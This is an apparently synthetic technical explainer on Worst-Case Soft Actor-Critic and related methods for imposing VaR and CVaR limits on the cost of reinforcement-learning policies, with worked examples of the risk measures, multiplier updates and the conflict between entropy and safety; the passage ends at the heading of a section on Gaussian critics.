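# Value-at-Risk constrained soft actor-critic: how limits on tail risk are imposed on reinforcement-learning policies and what they guarantee

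## What does soft actor-critic optimise, and what does a limit on tail risk add?

Value-at-Risk constrained soft actor-critic is a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. They train a policy, the rule by which a machine picks its actions, to earn as much reward as possible, subject to a stated limit on the cost of its worst episodes. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2018, mostly for problems with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. It maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and its objective contains no separate cost. Value-at-Risk (VaR) and conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) are older and come from finance, where they describe how large the losses on a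 bad day can be.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) combined soft actor-critic with a limit on tail risk in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, the central algorithm of the family. The name is a little misleading, because "worst case" means the average over the worst episodes, which make up a chosen share of all episodes. That average can be much milder than the worst possible outcome.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

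At each discrete step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and in the algorithms here it is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to some end condition, often a fixed number of steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot drives across a flat map towards a goal. It receives reward for getting closer, and a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazardous patch and 0 for every other step.

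Yang and colleagues follow an earlier proposal by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in keeping the reward and the cost separate and putting a limit on the cost. The alternative is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, but then somebody has to choose the multiple before training. If it is too small, the robot learns to drive straight through the hazards because the shortcut increases its total reward, and if it is too large, the robot may never leave the start. A limit is also easier to argue about, because a person who has never seen the reward function can understand "at most 25 steps in a hazard per episode".

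The formal name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function, the cost function, a cost limit d and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write C for the cost return, the sum of the costs in one episode. The standard problem is then:

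maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ).

One cost is enough here, but *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) states the same problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit.

C is random because both the policy's actions and the environment's responses are random, so the same policy can produce a small C in one episode and a very large C in another. The constraint above limits only the average of C over all episodes.

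The discount factor needs some care. It multiplies whatever happens at step t by γᵗ, which keeps long sums finite and allows one prediction function to serve at every step. But people state safety limits without discounting. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, the journal successor to the first WCSAC paper, convert an undiscounted limit d over T steps into a discounted one by assuming that cost arrives evenly through the episode:

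discounted limit = d(1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T).

For a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, this gives about 2.5. The result depends heavily on the assumption that costs are spread evenly. Twenty-five costs in the first 25 steps come to about 22 after discounting, nearly nine times the converted limit, while the same 25 costs in the last 25 steps come to about 0.001. Yang and colleagues concede that the assumption is not strictly correct, but reply that training applies the discounted limit from every state the agent has visited, not only the first, so a cluster of late costs still counts heavily in the states just before it. That is a reasonable defence of the approximation, but the limit used in training still differs from the one the designer has in mind. Below, C and d are discounted in the training equations and undiscounted in experimental results, unless the text says otherwise.

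### Plain soft actor-critic

The algorithm first appeared in January 2018, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). WCSAC builds on the revised version, for which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, removed one of the original networks and automated a setting that users had found hard to choose. Its objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

maximise Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))].

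H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions the policy takes in state s. It is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions than when it concentrates on a few. The weight α is called the temperature, and as it goes to zero the objective reduces to the ordinary reward objective.

Haarnoja and colleagues give two main reasons for rewarding randomness with an entropy bonus. The agent keeps trying alternatives while still dropping the clearly hopeless ones, and when several actions look equally good, it keeps choosing among them instead of settling early on one. They also report that the resulting policies cope better with disturbances.

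Training alternates between a critic, which predicts how much reward and entropy will follow a given action in a given state, and an actor, which is the policy itself. The critic's prediction is Q(s, a). For a recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, the critic's target is

y = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)),

where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy in s′. The algorithm adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y. The target contains the critic's own prediction one step later, so the critic is partly learning from itself. To keep this loop stable the algorithm computes the target with a slow-moving copy of the network, which shifts by 0.5 per cent towards the current one at each update.

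There are in fact two reward critics, which the algorithm trains independently, and it uses the smaller of their two predictions both in the target and in the actor's update. The reason is a selection effect. The actor looks for actions with high predicted value, and some actions have a high prediction only because the critic is wrong about them. Two independent critics seldom err upwards on the same action, so taking the minimum removes much of the bias. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but two made learning significantly faster on the harder tasks. (For a cost critic the cautious choice would run the other way, since there the dangerous error is a prediction that is too low.)

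The transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that held a million transitions in the 2018 experiments, and each update draws a random batch of 256. Past transitions can be reused because the target needs only r and s′ from the record. The algorithm samples the next action anew from the current policy, so a transition that an older policy produced can still be used to train the critic for the current one. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this recursive form of the target as the reason that soft actor-critic needs fewer interactions with the environment. Algorithms without it, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), need new samples for nearly every update. Yang and colleagues point out that needing fewer interactions also helps with safety, because every interaction during training is another chance to do something unsafe.

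The actor's update follows from an idealised rule. In each state, the new policy should come as close as possible to a distribution that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). A low temperature makes this distribution sharp around the best action and a high one makes it flat. In practice the algorithm minimises, over states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy,

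E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)].

The policy network outputs a mean and a spread for each action dimension. The algorithm adds noise scaled by the spread to the mean, then squashes the result into the allowed range. This makes the action a smooth function of the network's weights and the noise, so the gradient of the critic's Q-value with respect to the action, which gives the direction in which to change the action, can be backpropagated to the policy's weights.

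What remains is the temperature. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore turned the question around and asked for the highest reward subject to a minimum average entropy H̄. The temperature becomes the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint, meaning the weight that training adjusts until the constraint holds. The algorithm takes gradient steps on

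J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − α H̄],

which lower α when the policy's entropy is above H̄ and raise it when the entropy is below. Their default for H̄ is minus the number of action dimensions, for instance −6 for a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions.)

So plain soft actor-critic already solves a constrained problem, adjusting a weight up or down in response to violations of its entropy minimum. WCSAC handles its cost limit in the same way, with a second adjustable weight, λ. The two constraints conflict to some extent, because a policy that must stay random will sometimes enter a hazard. Yang and colleagues therefore advise a low entropy minimum in safety-critical tasks, or none at all.

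Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for a fixed temperature and a finite set of actions, alternating exact evaluation and exact improvement converges to the best policy in the chosen class. The practical algorithm uses continuous actions, neural networks and single gradient steps, so the theorem does not apply to it, although it motivates the algorithm. The convergence argument for the temperature update relies on convexity assumptions that neural networks also violate. Discounting makes the objective slightly imprecise as well, because the algorithm then optimises something closer to the average discounted return from all the states it visits.

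The case for the algorithm is therefore mostly empirical, but it is good. On simulated control benchmarks with five random seeds each, it roughly matched other algorithms on easy tasks and did much better on hard ones. The Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk from about two hours of real-world experience, without a simulator, and then handled slopes and steps that were not in its training. A robotic hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when given the valve's position, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports success in autonomous racing with some extensions to the algorithm, but notes that the standard version easily overfits when its input is camera images, unless the user adds remedies such as data augmentation.

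None of these results involved a separate cost. On the Minitaur, Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with falls by penalising steep pitch angles and over-extended front legs inside the reward. Constrained methods try to replace this kind of hand-weighting. Without such penalties, nothing in the algorithm's objective discourages harm. In one of Yang and colleagues' harder navigation tasks, plain soft actor-critic averaged 201 unsafe steps per episode at the end of training, while the task's limit was 25.

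### Value-at-Risk and conditional Value-at-Risk

A limit on the average cost would have caught that failure. VaR and CVaR are useful for failures that an average can hide. Both measures need a tail level ε, the fraction of episodes that count as the worst, so ε = 0.1 means the worst tenth.

VaR is the smallest number that the cost return exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε(C) = min{η : P(C > η) ≤ ε}.

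It follows that VaR_ε(C) ≤ d is equivalent to P(C > d) ≤ ε, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. A limit on VaR limits the probability of a breach, which is an episode whose cost return exceeds d. Engineers call this limit a chance constraint.

CVaR is the average cost over the worst ε share of episodes. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, who use another name for the same quantity, show that it equals the average of VaR over all tail levels from 0 to ε:

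CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR_u(C) du.

At ε = 1 the worst share is every episode, and CVaR is the ordinary mean. There is also a formula that needs no prior knowledge of VaR:

CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of {η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε}.

This is the basis of the method introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000). The minimisation also gives VaR, which is a value of η at which the minimum occurs.

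Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes, with a cost of 5 in 92 of them, 20 in five and 200 in three. We treat these costs as the whole distribution and set ε = 0.05.

- The mean is (92 × 5 + 5 × 20 + 3 × 200)/100 = 11.6.
- VaR is 20. Eight per cent of episodes cost more than 5, which is too many; 3 per cent cost more than 20, which is within the allowance.
- CVaR is the average of the five costliest episodes, three at 200 and two at 20, which is 640/5 = 128. The minimisation formula agrees: at η = 20 it gives 20 + (0.03 × 180)/0.05 = 128, and it gives more at η = 5 (137) or η = 200 (200).

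The policy's mean cost and VaR are within the cost limit of 25, but its CVaR is five times the limit.

If the three disasters cost 2,000 each instead of 200, VaR is still 20, because the number of episodes above 20 has not changed. CVaR rises to 1,208. The mean rises to 65.6 and now breaks the limit as well, so a limit on VaR is the weakest of the three on this distribution. The mean detects rare disasters poorly but, unlike VaR, it rises with their size.

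Both WCSAC papers define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution but not for this example. Here it would average all eight episodes that cost 20 or more and give 87.5, which satisfies a limit of 100 even though the true CVaR is 128. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that when many episodes cost exactly VaR, the average should include only enough of them to fill the ε share. In the example, that puts a weight of 0.4 on 20 and 0.6 on 200, which gives 128. This report uses the general definition from *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, which covers distributions where many episodes share the same cost. Such distributions are normal in this field, since most benchmarks count unsafe steps in whole numbers.

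VaR is safer to estimate than CVaR when the model of the tail is poor, because it does not depend on the far tail. Its estimates are also statistically more stable. Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR's indifference to extreme losses can help or hurt. CVaR gives an adequate picture of extreme risk only if the extremes are estimated correctly, which is difficult in reinforcement learning because the agent sees few disasters and a neural network has to estimate the rest.

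CVaR, however, has better mathematical properties. It changes continuously with ε and is convex, which suits optimisation, whereas VaR can jump. The VaR of a sum can also exceed the sum of the VaRs. Suppose a robot must pass two independent hazards, each of which causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise none. At ε = 0.05 the VaR of each hazard is 0, but the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, so the VaR of the whole trip is 100. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. In this example each hazard has a CVaR of 80, and the trip has a CVaR of 103.2, which is below the sum of 160.

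### The same limit on the mean, on VaR and on CVaR

Yang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a limit on mean cost with a two-step task. At each step the agent either moves, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays, which brings neither. There is no discounting, and the limit on an episode's total cost is d = 1.95, so an episode with two moves breaches it with a cost of 2. The policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. After a first move its expected total cost is 1.9, which is within the limit, yet 81 per cent of all episodes breach it.

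We can compare the three limits exactly if we change the policy slightly, so that the agent always moves at the first step and moves with probability q at the second. The expected reward and the expected cost are then both 1 + q, and the probability of a breach is q.

A limit of 1.95 on the mean cost requires 1 + q ≤ 1.95, so q can be as high as 0.95. A limit on VaR at ε = 0.1 requires a breach probability of at most 0.1, so q can be as high as 0.1. CVaR at ε = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. When q is at most 0.1, this tenth contains all the episodes that cost 2, and its other episodes cost 1. The average is therefore (2q + (0.1 − q))/0.1 = 1 + 10q, which stays within 1.95 up to q = 0.095.

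| Limit of 1.95 on | Largest q | Expected reward | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| VaR at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.095 | 0.095 |

The best policy under the limit on the mean exceeds that limit in 19 episodes out of 20. It still satisfies the constraint, because its total in those episodes is 2, only slightly above the limit of 1.95, and the occasional episode with a lower total brings the average back under. Montenegro and colleagues make the general point that expected cost may not be a reliable index of safe behaviour.

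VaR and CVaR look almost interchangeable in the table only because of where d lies. If d is lowered to 1.5, the VaR limit still allows q = 0.1, since an episode costs either 1 or 2, but the CVaR limit allows only q = 0.05. The WCSAC papers define CVaR more loosely, and their definition, read literally, would allow exactly the same policies as VaR at this limit. At q = 0.1, it averages over every episode that costs at least 1, which is all of them, and gives 1.1.

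The fall in reward from 1.95 to about 1.1 should not be taken as typical. Reward and cost are the same thing in this task, so the loss of reward from caution is as large as it can be.

In general, however, every policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the VaR limit with the same d and ε, and its breach probability is at most ε. This is because CVaR averages costs over the worst ε share of episodes, and every cost in that share is at least VaR, so CVaR_ε(C) ≥ VaR_ε(C). The converse is false, since the policy with q = 0.1 has a VaR of 1 and a CVaR of 2, and so meets the VaR limit of 1.95 but fails the CVaR limit. Tangri and Calliess call CVaR a "safe approximation" of VaR. A designer who only wants a bound on the breach probability can get it by imposing the CVaR limit, but this rules out some acceptable policies.

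CVaR is also never below the mean, so any policy that meets a limit on CVaR meets the same limit on the mean. VaR can be above or below the mean, so meeting a limit on one doesn't guarantee meeting it on the other. The policy with q = 0.95 meets the limit on the mean but fails the one on VaR, and the 100 episodes with disasters of 2,000 do the reverse.

The idea of training under either tail limit is older than soft actor-critic. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, derived algorithms for both a chance constraint and a CVaR constraint on cumulative cost. Their objective was to minimise expected cumulative cost, however, with no separate reward to earn. WCSAC keeps the two signals apart and chooses CVaR, and most of its successors have to be read against that choice; methods that constrain VaR directly form a smaller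 group. With the entropy requirement of soft actor-critic included, the full problem is:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d and average entropy ≥ H̄.

### Notation

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π | Policy | Probability of each action in each state |
| γ | Discount factor | Weight γᵗ on whatever happens at step t |
| C | Cost return | Sum of the costs in one episode |
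| d | Cost limit | Number that the chosen measure of C must not exceed |
| ε | Tail level | Share of worst episodes that the limit concerns |
| VaR_ε | Value-at-Risk | Smallest cost that C exceeds with probability at most ε |
| CVaR_ε | Conditional Value-at-Risk | Average of C over the worst ε share of episodes |
| Q | Critic | Predicted future reward (or cost) from a state and an action |
| α | Temperature | Weight on the policy's entropy |
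| λ | Multiplier | Adjustable weight on the cost term |

The original papers use different symbols. In the 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues, α is the tail level, β the temperature and κ the multiplier. Tangri and Calliess use ε as here but write ℓ for the cost limit. Errors are most likely when reading the finance literature. Sarykalin and colleagues give the confidence level 1 − ε, so their 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05 here, and Acerbi and Tasche represent losses as low values instead of high ones.

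## How does the algorithm train a policy under a CVaR limit?

WCSAC solves this problem by adding a critic that predicts cost and a multiplier λ to soft actor-critic. The multiplier sets how heavily the predicted cost counts against the reward. An earlier algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, has the same two parts but limits only the average cost. The two algorithms differ by a single term, so it is easier to start with SAC-Lagrangian.

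### SAC-Lagrangian

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, wanted the Minitaur robot to learn to walk without a person standing by to pick it up. Falls could damage its motors, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a training episode. The 2018 experiments had penalised tilting in the reward, but Ha and colleagues instead set limits of 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll. The safety margin at each time step is the distance to the closer limit, and the average margin must not be negative. A second critic predicts the future sum of these margins. The actor's loss includes this prediction, weighted by λ, which rises while the average margin is negative.

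On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no manual resets and the third needed two, whereas the earlier work had needed hundreds. Part of this improvement came from a scheduler that switched between walking forwards and backwards to keep the robot inside the training area.

That limit applies to each time step separately, whereas the problem here limits the cost of a whole episode. Yang and colleagues adapt the method by training a cost critic Q_c(s, a), which predicts the average discounted cost that will follow action a in state s. Training then minimises two losses:

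actor: E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a)]

multiplier: E[λ(d − Q_c(s, a))]

The first two terms of the actor's loss are the same as in plain soft actor-critic. The third is λ times the predicted cost. Minimising the second loss raises λ when the predicted cost is above d and lowers it otherwise.

Ha and colleagues adjusted their multiplier using the tilt the robot measured, but this algorithm adjusts it using the cost critic's prediction. If the critic underestimates costs, the policy takes too much risk and the multiplier fails to correct it.

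### Replacing the mean with CVaR

WCSAC replaces Q_c(s, a) with Γ(s, a), an estimate of the CVaR, at tail level ε, of the discounted cost that will follow action a in state s. The losses become:

actor: E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ Γ(s, a)]

multiplier: E[λ(d − Γ(s, a))]

At ε = 1, CVaR is the mean, so Γ equals Q_c and the algorithm reduces to SAC-Lagrangian. When ε < 1, the cost critic has to predict the distribution of future cost, because the mean does not determine CVaR. The critic can do this in several ways, but the training loop only needs a number Γ(s, a) and its gradient with respect to the action.

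Suppose one action always leads to a cost of 1, while another leads to a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 0 otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1, so SAC-Lagrangian applies a penalty of λ to each. At ε = 0.1, WCSAC applies a penalty of λ to the first and 10λ to the second.

The actor's loss comes from the same rule as in soft actor-critic, which moves the policy in each state towards a distribution proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). WCSAC substitutes a net value, X(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λΓ(s, a), so that the target distribution is

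p(a|s) = exp(X(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy network can usually produce only simple bell-shaped distributions (squashed into the allowed range), so it cannot match p exactly. The algorithm looks for the closest distribution it can produce, which is why this step is known as a projection. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) over actions from π. Inserting p gives

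KL = E[log π(a|s) − X(s, a)/α + log Z(s)].

Z(s) does not depend on the weights of the new policy, so dropping it leaves the minimum where it was. Multiplying the rest by α and writing out X gives the actor's loss above. (Both WCSAC papers have a stray minus sign in an intermediate line of this derivation, but the loss they arrive at is correct.)

Changing λ also changes how likely each action is under the target distribution. For example, a state might offer a shortcut with Q = 10 and Γ = 3, and a detour with Q = 9.5 and Γ = 1, at a temperature of 0.2. When λ = 0, the shortcut is exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12, times as likely as the detour. At λ = 0.25 the net values are equal, so the two actions are equally likely. At λ = 0.5 the detour is about 12 times as likely as the shortcut. So λ sets how heavily tail cost counts against reward, and at a low temperature a modest change in λ can reverse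 which action the policy prefers.

Yang and colleagues state that this update guarantees an improved policy as measured by X, citing the proof for soft actor-critic. That holds for ε = 1 with λ fixed, because X is then the ordinary soft value for a reward of r − λc. For smaller ε the proof does not carry over directly, because it relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of what comes next. CVaR has no such equation. Suppose the next state is harmless with probability 0.9 and leads to a certain cost of 10 with probability 0.1. CVaR computed from the next state is either 0 or 10, which averages to 1, but CVaR at ε = 0.1 computed one step earlier is 10. The WCSAC update is still a sensible heuristic, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence proof for the whole algorithm.

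### The limit and the multiplier

Γ measures discounted cost, so the limit in the multiplier's loss must be in the same units. The conversion formula above gives this limit. The 2021 experiments used d = 15, γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Fifteen unsafe steps in 1,000 is 0.015 per step, and the discount weights add up to almost exactly 100, so the limit in training is about 1.5.

Without the conversion, a policy that spent 150 steps of every episode in a hazard, spread evenly, would exactly meet the limit of 15. Yang and colleagues use the same formula at every tail level, but costs in the worst episodes probably come in clusters. Keeping Γ below 1.5 therefore does not prove that the undiscounted CVaR is below 15.

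One update of the multiplier starts from λ = 1 and uses a step size of 0.05. The derivative of λ(d − Γ) with respect to λ is d − Γ.

- If Γ averages 2.1 over the batch, the derivative is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6. Gradient descent moves against it, so λ becomes 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.03.
- If Γ averages 1.2, the derivative is 0.3 and λ becomes 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.985.

A single step in λ barely changes the policy, but the steps add up. If Γ stayed at 2.1 for a thousand updates, λ would reach 31. The steps have to be small because the loss is linear in λ. As *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, minimising the loss exactly for a fixed policy would make λ jump between zero and its maximum whenever the cost crossed the limit.

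λ must also stay non-negative, since a negative price would reward the agent for causing harm. The journal version of WCSAC ensures this by training an unrestricted number x and setting λ = log(1 + eˣ), a function called softplus. This changes the size of the steps. With plain gradient descent on x and the same step size, the first update above takes λ only to about 1.012. At λ = 0.1 the same violation would add about 0.0003, some 44 times less than at λ = 1. A multiplier that has sunk close to zero during a safe period is therefore slow to recover, although optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, reduce the problem.

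This is one reason to give the multiplier a higher learning rate than the networks. Yang and colleagues recommend this because, in practice, λ grows too slowly at a low rate to make the policy safe. They suggest a larger gap between the rates in complex and safety-critical tasks. Their advice differs from the textbook method, which optimises the policy fully before each small step of the multiplier. A fast multiplier can overshoot, because λ keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting to earlier increases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that gradient updates can oscillate in this way.

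The loss is also weaker than the stated constraint. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ(s, a) ≤ d at every state and action it visits, but the algorithm updates the multiplier λ using only the average over a batch. Suppose d is between 1.2 and 2.2, and Γ is 0.2 for half of the batch and 2.2 for the other half. The average is 1.2, so λ falls even though half of the sampled states are over the limit.

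The batch also comes from the replay buffer, which contains states that older policies visited, but the limit should apply from the start of an episode. Yang and colleagues argue that using these states is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are long, because any visited state can then be treated as a starting point. They also argue that the buffer comes to resemble the current policy's behaviour during training, and say that the method works well in practice even when those conditions don't hold.

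Some successors update the multiplier λ without using the cost critic's prediction. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) keeps the same form of actor loss but updates λ from the CVaR of the total costs in recent episodes, so errors in the cost critic do not affect the multiplier directly.

### One iteration from start to finish

The WCSAC training loop has the same outline as that of soft actor-critic. Each iteration runs as follows.

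1. **Act.** The agent samples an action from the current policy and executes it. The environment returns a reward, a cost and the next state.
2. **Store.** The transition (s, a, r, c, s′) goes into the replay buffer. Plain soft actor-critic stores the same record without c.
3. **Sample.** The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and computes Γ for the states in it, using actions from the current policy.
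4. **Update the critics.** Both reward critics move towards the usual target, which includes the entropy bonus. The cost critic moves towards a target made from the recorded cost c and its own discounted prediction for s′. This target contains no entropy term.
5. **Update the actor.** The policy's weights take a gradient step on E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λΓ(s, a)], with the smaller of the two reward predictions as Q. The gradient passes through the sampled action into both Q and Γ, so the policy shifts towards actions with more predicted reward and a lighter cost tail.
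6. **Update the temperature.** α adjusts to the entropy minimum H̄ as in plain soft actor-critic.
7. **Update the multiplier.** λ rises if the average Γ is above the discounted limit and falls if it is below.
8. **Update the target networks.** The slow-moving copies of the reward and cost critics shift slightly towards the current ones.

The first two steps can run several times before the other six run, and those six can repeat before the agent acts again. The 2021 experiments ran for 100 epochs of 30,000 environment steps each, or three million in total.

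The reward critics' targets don't include λ or the cost, and the cost critic's target doesn't include the reward, so the reward and cost critics affect each other only through the policy. A new value of λ takes effect at the next actor update, and none of the critics has to relearn anything because of it. A single critic trained on r − λc would be simpler, but its target would shift because λ changes at every update. It would also merge reward and cost into one number, making it impossible to recover the tail of the cost alone.

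In step 1 the agent executes whatever action it samples. The limit influences behaviour only later, through the gradients, so nothing in the loop blocks a dangerous action. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot ensure safety during training, and that their method is mainly about the performance of the final policy.

### Entropy against safety

Steps 6 and 7 can work against each other. Raising α spreads the policy over more actions, and near a hazard some of those actions lead into it. Raising λ concentrates the policy on actions with a light cost tail, which lowers its entropy and causes α to rise again. If no policy can satisfy both constraints, both weights tend to keep rising, and the reward influences the policy less and less.

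If actions range from −1 to 1 and follow a normal distribution (ignoring the squashing at the ends), the default entropy minimum H̄ of −1 per action dimension corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Lowering the minimum by 1 per dimension divides the standard deviation by e, to about 0.03. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the policy's entropy to fall to this minimum in ordinary tasks, because the policy with the highest expected reward is normally deterministic. So in practice the designer's choice of H̄ largely determines how noisy the final policy will be.

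*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the entropy bonus leads to the wrong decision even after training has converged. In the first state, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, the reward is 1 for actions within 0.1 of zero and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every action. The entropy temperature is 1.

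A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w. In the good state the agent has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, so it can get at most about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. In the bad state it can act at random, which gives −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bad state therefore scores higher under the objective. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft actor-critic settled on the bad half of the actions, while PPO, which they used as a method that does not maximise entropy, found the good half. They report a similar failure with a simulated quadrotor, which soft actor-critic could control under simplified dynamics but not under realistic ones.

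By the same arithmetic, either a lower temperature or a larger penalty could fix this. At any temperature below about 0.87, the good state has the higher value, which supports Yang and colleagues' advice to set a low entropy minimum or leave it out. If every action in the bad state lost 2 instead of 1, that state's value would be −1.31, well below the good state's. In WCSAC, λΓ can supply the larger penalty, provided that the harm counts as cost and the cost critic predicts it.

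Entropy can even improve safety if failure is penalised enough. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that maximising entropy while penalising failure produces policies that stay safe under stronger action noise than in training. This makes sense because a policy can be random at little risk only where many actions are safe, so the entropy bonus steers it towards states with room for error and away from hazards. But where the only route is narrow, the bonus makes it harder to follow accurately. Agents that must coordinate may face a similar difficulty. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) finds that maximising policy entropy is bad practice for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements, and considers rewarding them for reaching new observations instead.

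There are still reasons to keep some entropy in WCSAC. Early in training, the agent has to explore to learn about the environment. The entropy minimum also applies to an average over states, so the policy can be less random near a hazard and more random in open space. And under a cost limit, the best policy may be random. In the two-step task above, the best policy under each limit moved at the second step with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because always moving broke the limit and never moving left part of the allowed cost unused.

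### Risk in the objective instead of a limit

*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC) before WCSAC. Like WCSAC, DSAC combines soft actor-critic with predictions of a whole distribution, but it solves a different problem. Its only signal is the reward, so it has no separate cost, limit d or multiplier. Its critics predict the distribution of future reward, and its risk-sensitive variant maximises a risk measure of that distribution plus the entropy bonus. This measure can be CVaR, which here is the average reward over the worst share of outcomes.

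The designer of a DSAC agent therefore chooses how much weight bad outcomes get and has to accept the resulting level of risk. In WCSAC, the designer chooses the permitted level of risk instead, and the algorithm searches for the weight, λ, during training. If λ were held constant, WCSAC would be close to DSAC because it would make a fixed trade-off between reward and tail risk, though it would still use two signals instead of one.

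In Ma and colleagues' experiments, replacing the usual objective with CVaR improved the worst outcomes in a simple task but lowered returns overall in a harder version. In the simple task, a point mass has to reach a goal past a danger zone that imposes random penalties. Training on CVaR at a tail level of 0.1 improved the average return of the worst tenth of episodes from −13.6 to −10.8 and hardly changed the overall average (−7.2 before, −7.4 after). In the harder version, a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk as well as to navigate. Training on CVaR gave an average return of −920, against −442 for ordinary training, and the worst tenth of episodes was also about twice as bad. Ma and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, since the CVaR objective puts too little weight on the better outcomes. A milder risk measure that reweights the whole distribution did best in that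 task, both on average and in the tail.

WCSAC avoids this problem because its reward critics still predict the ordinary mean, so good outcomes keep their full weight. A large λ can also discourage exploration, but λ falls again once the policy is within the limit. This adjustment also removes the incentive to reduce risk further below d. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the policies trained at tail levels of 0.9 and 1 still crossed the hazard where the limit allowed it, because the shorter path earned more reward.

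## How is the tail of the cost distribution estimated?

The cost critic must estimate the distribution of the cost that follows an action from single steps, each of which records one cost, usually zero, and one next state. The agent never observes Γ(s, a), the CVaR of that cost, during training. Any error in the upper tail of the estimated distribution directly affects the actor's loss and the multiplier.

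CVaR has no Bellman equation, but the distribution as a whole does. Write C(s, a) for the random discounted cost that follows action a in state s. Then

C(s, a) =ᵈ c(s, a) + γ C(s′, a′),

where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same distribution. To compute the right-hand side, take the distribution of future cost at each possible next state and action, multiply its costs by γ, add the immediate cost c, and mix the results in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example, where the next state is harmless with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a certain cost of 10 (with no immediate cost and no discounting), the mixture keeps both outcomes, so its CVaR at ε = 0.1 comes out correctly as 10.

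A network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so a critic has to keep a summary of it. The 2021 version of WCSAC keeps the mean and variance and assumes a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The journal paper adds a version that learns the quantile function.

### The Gaussian critic

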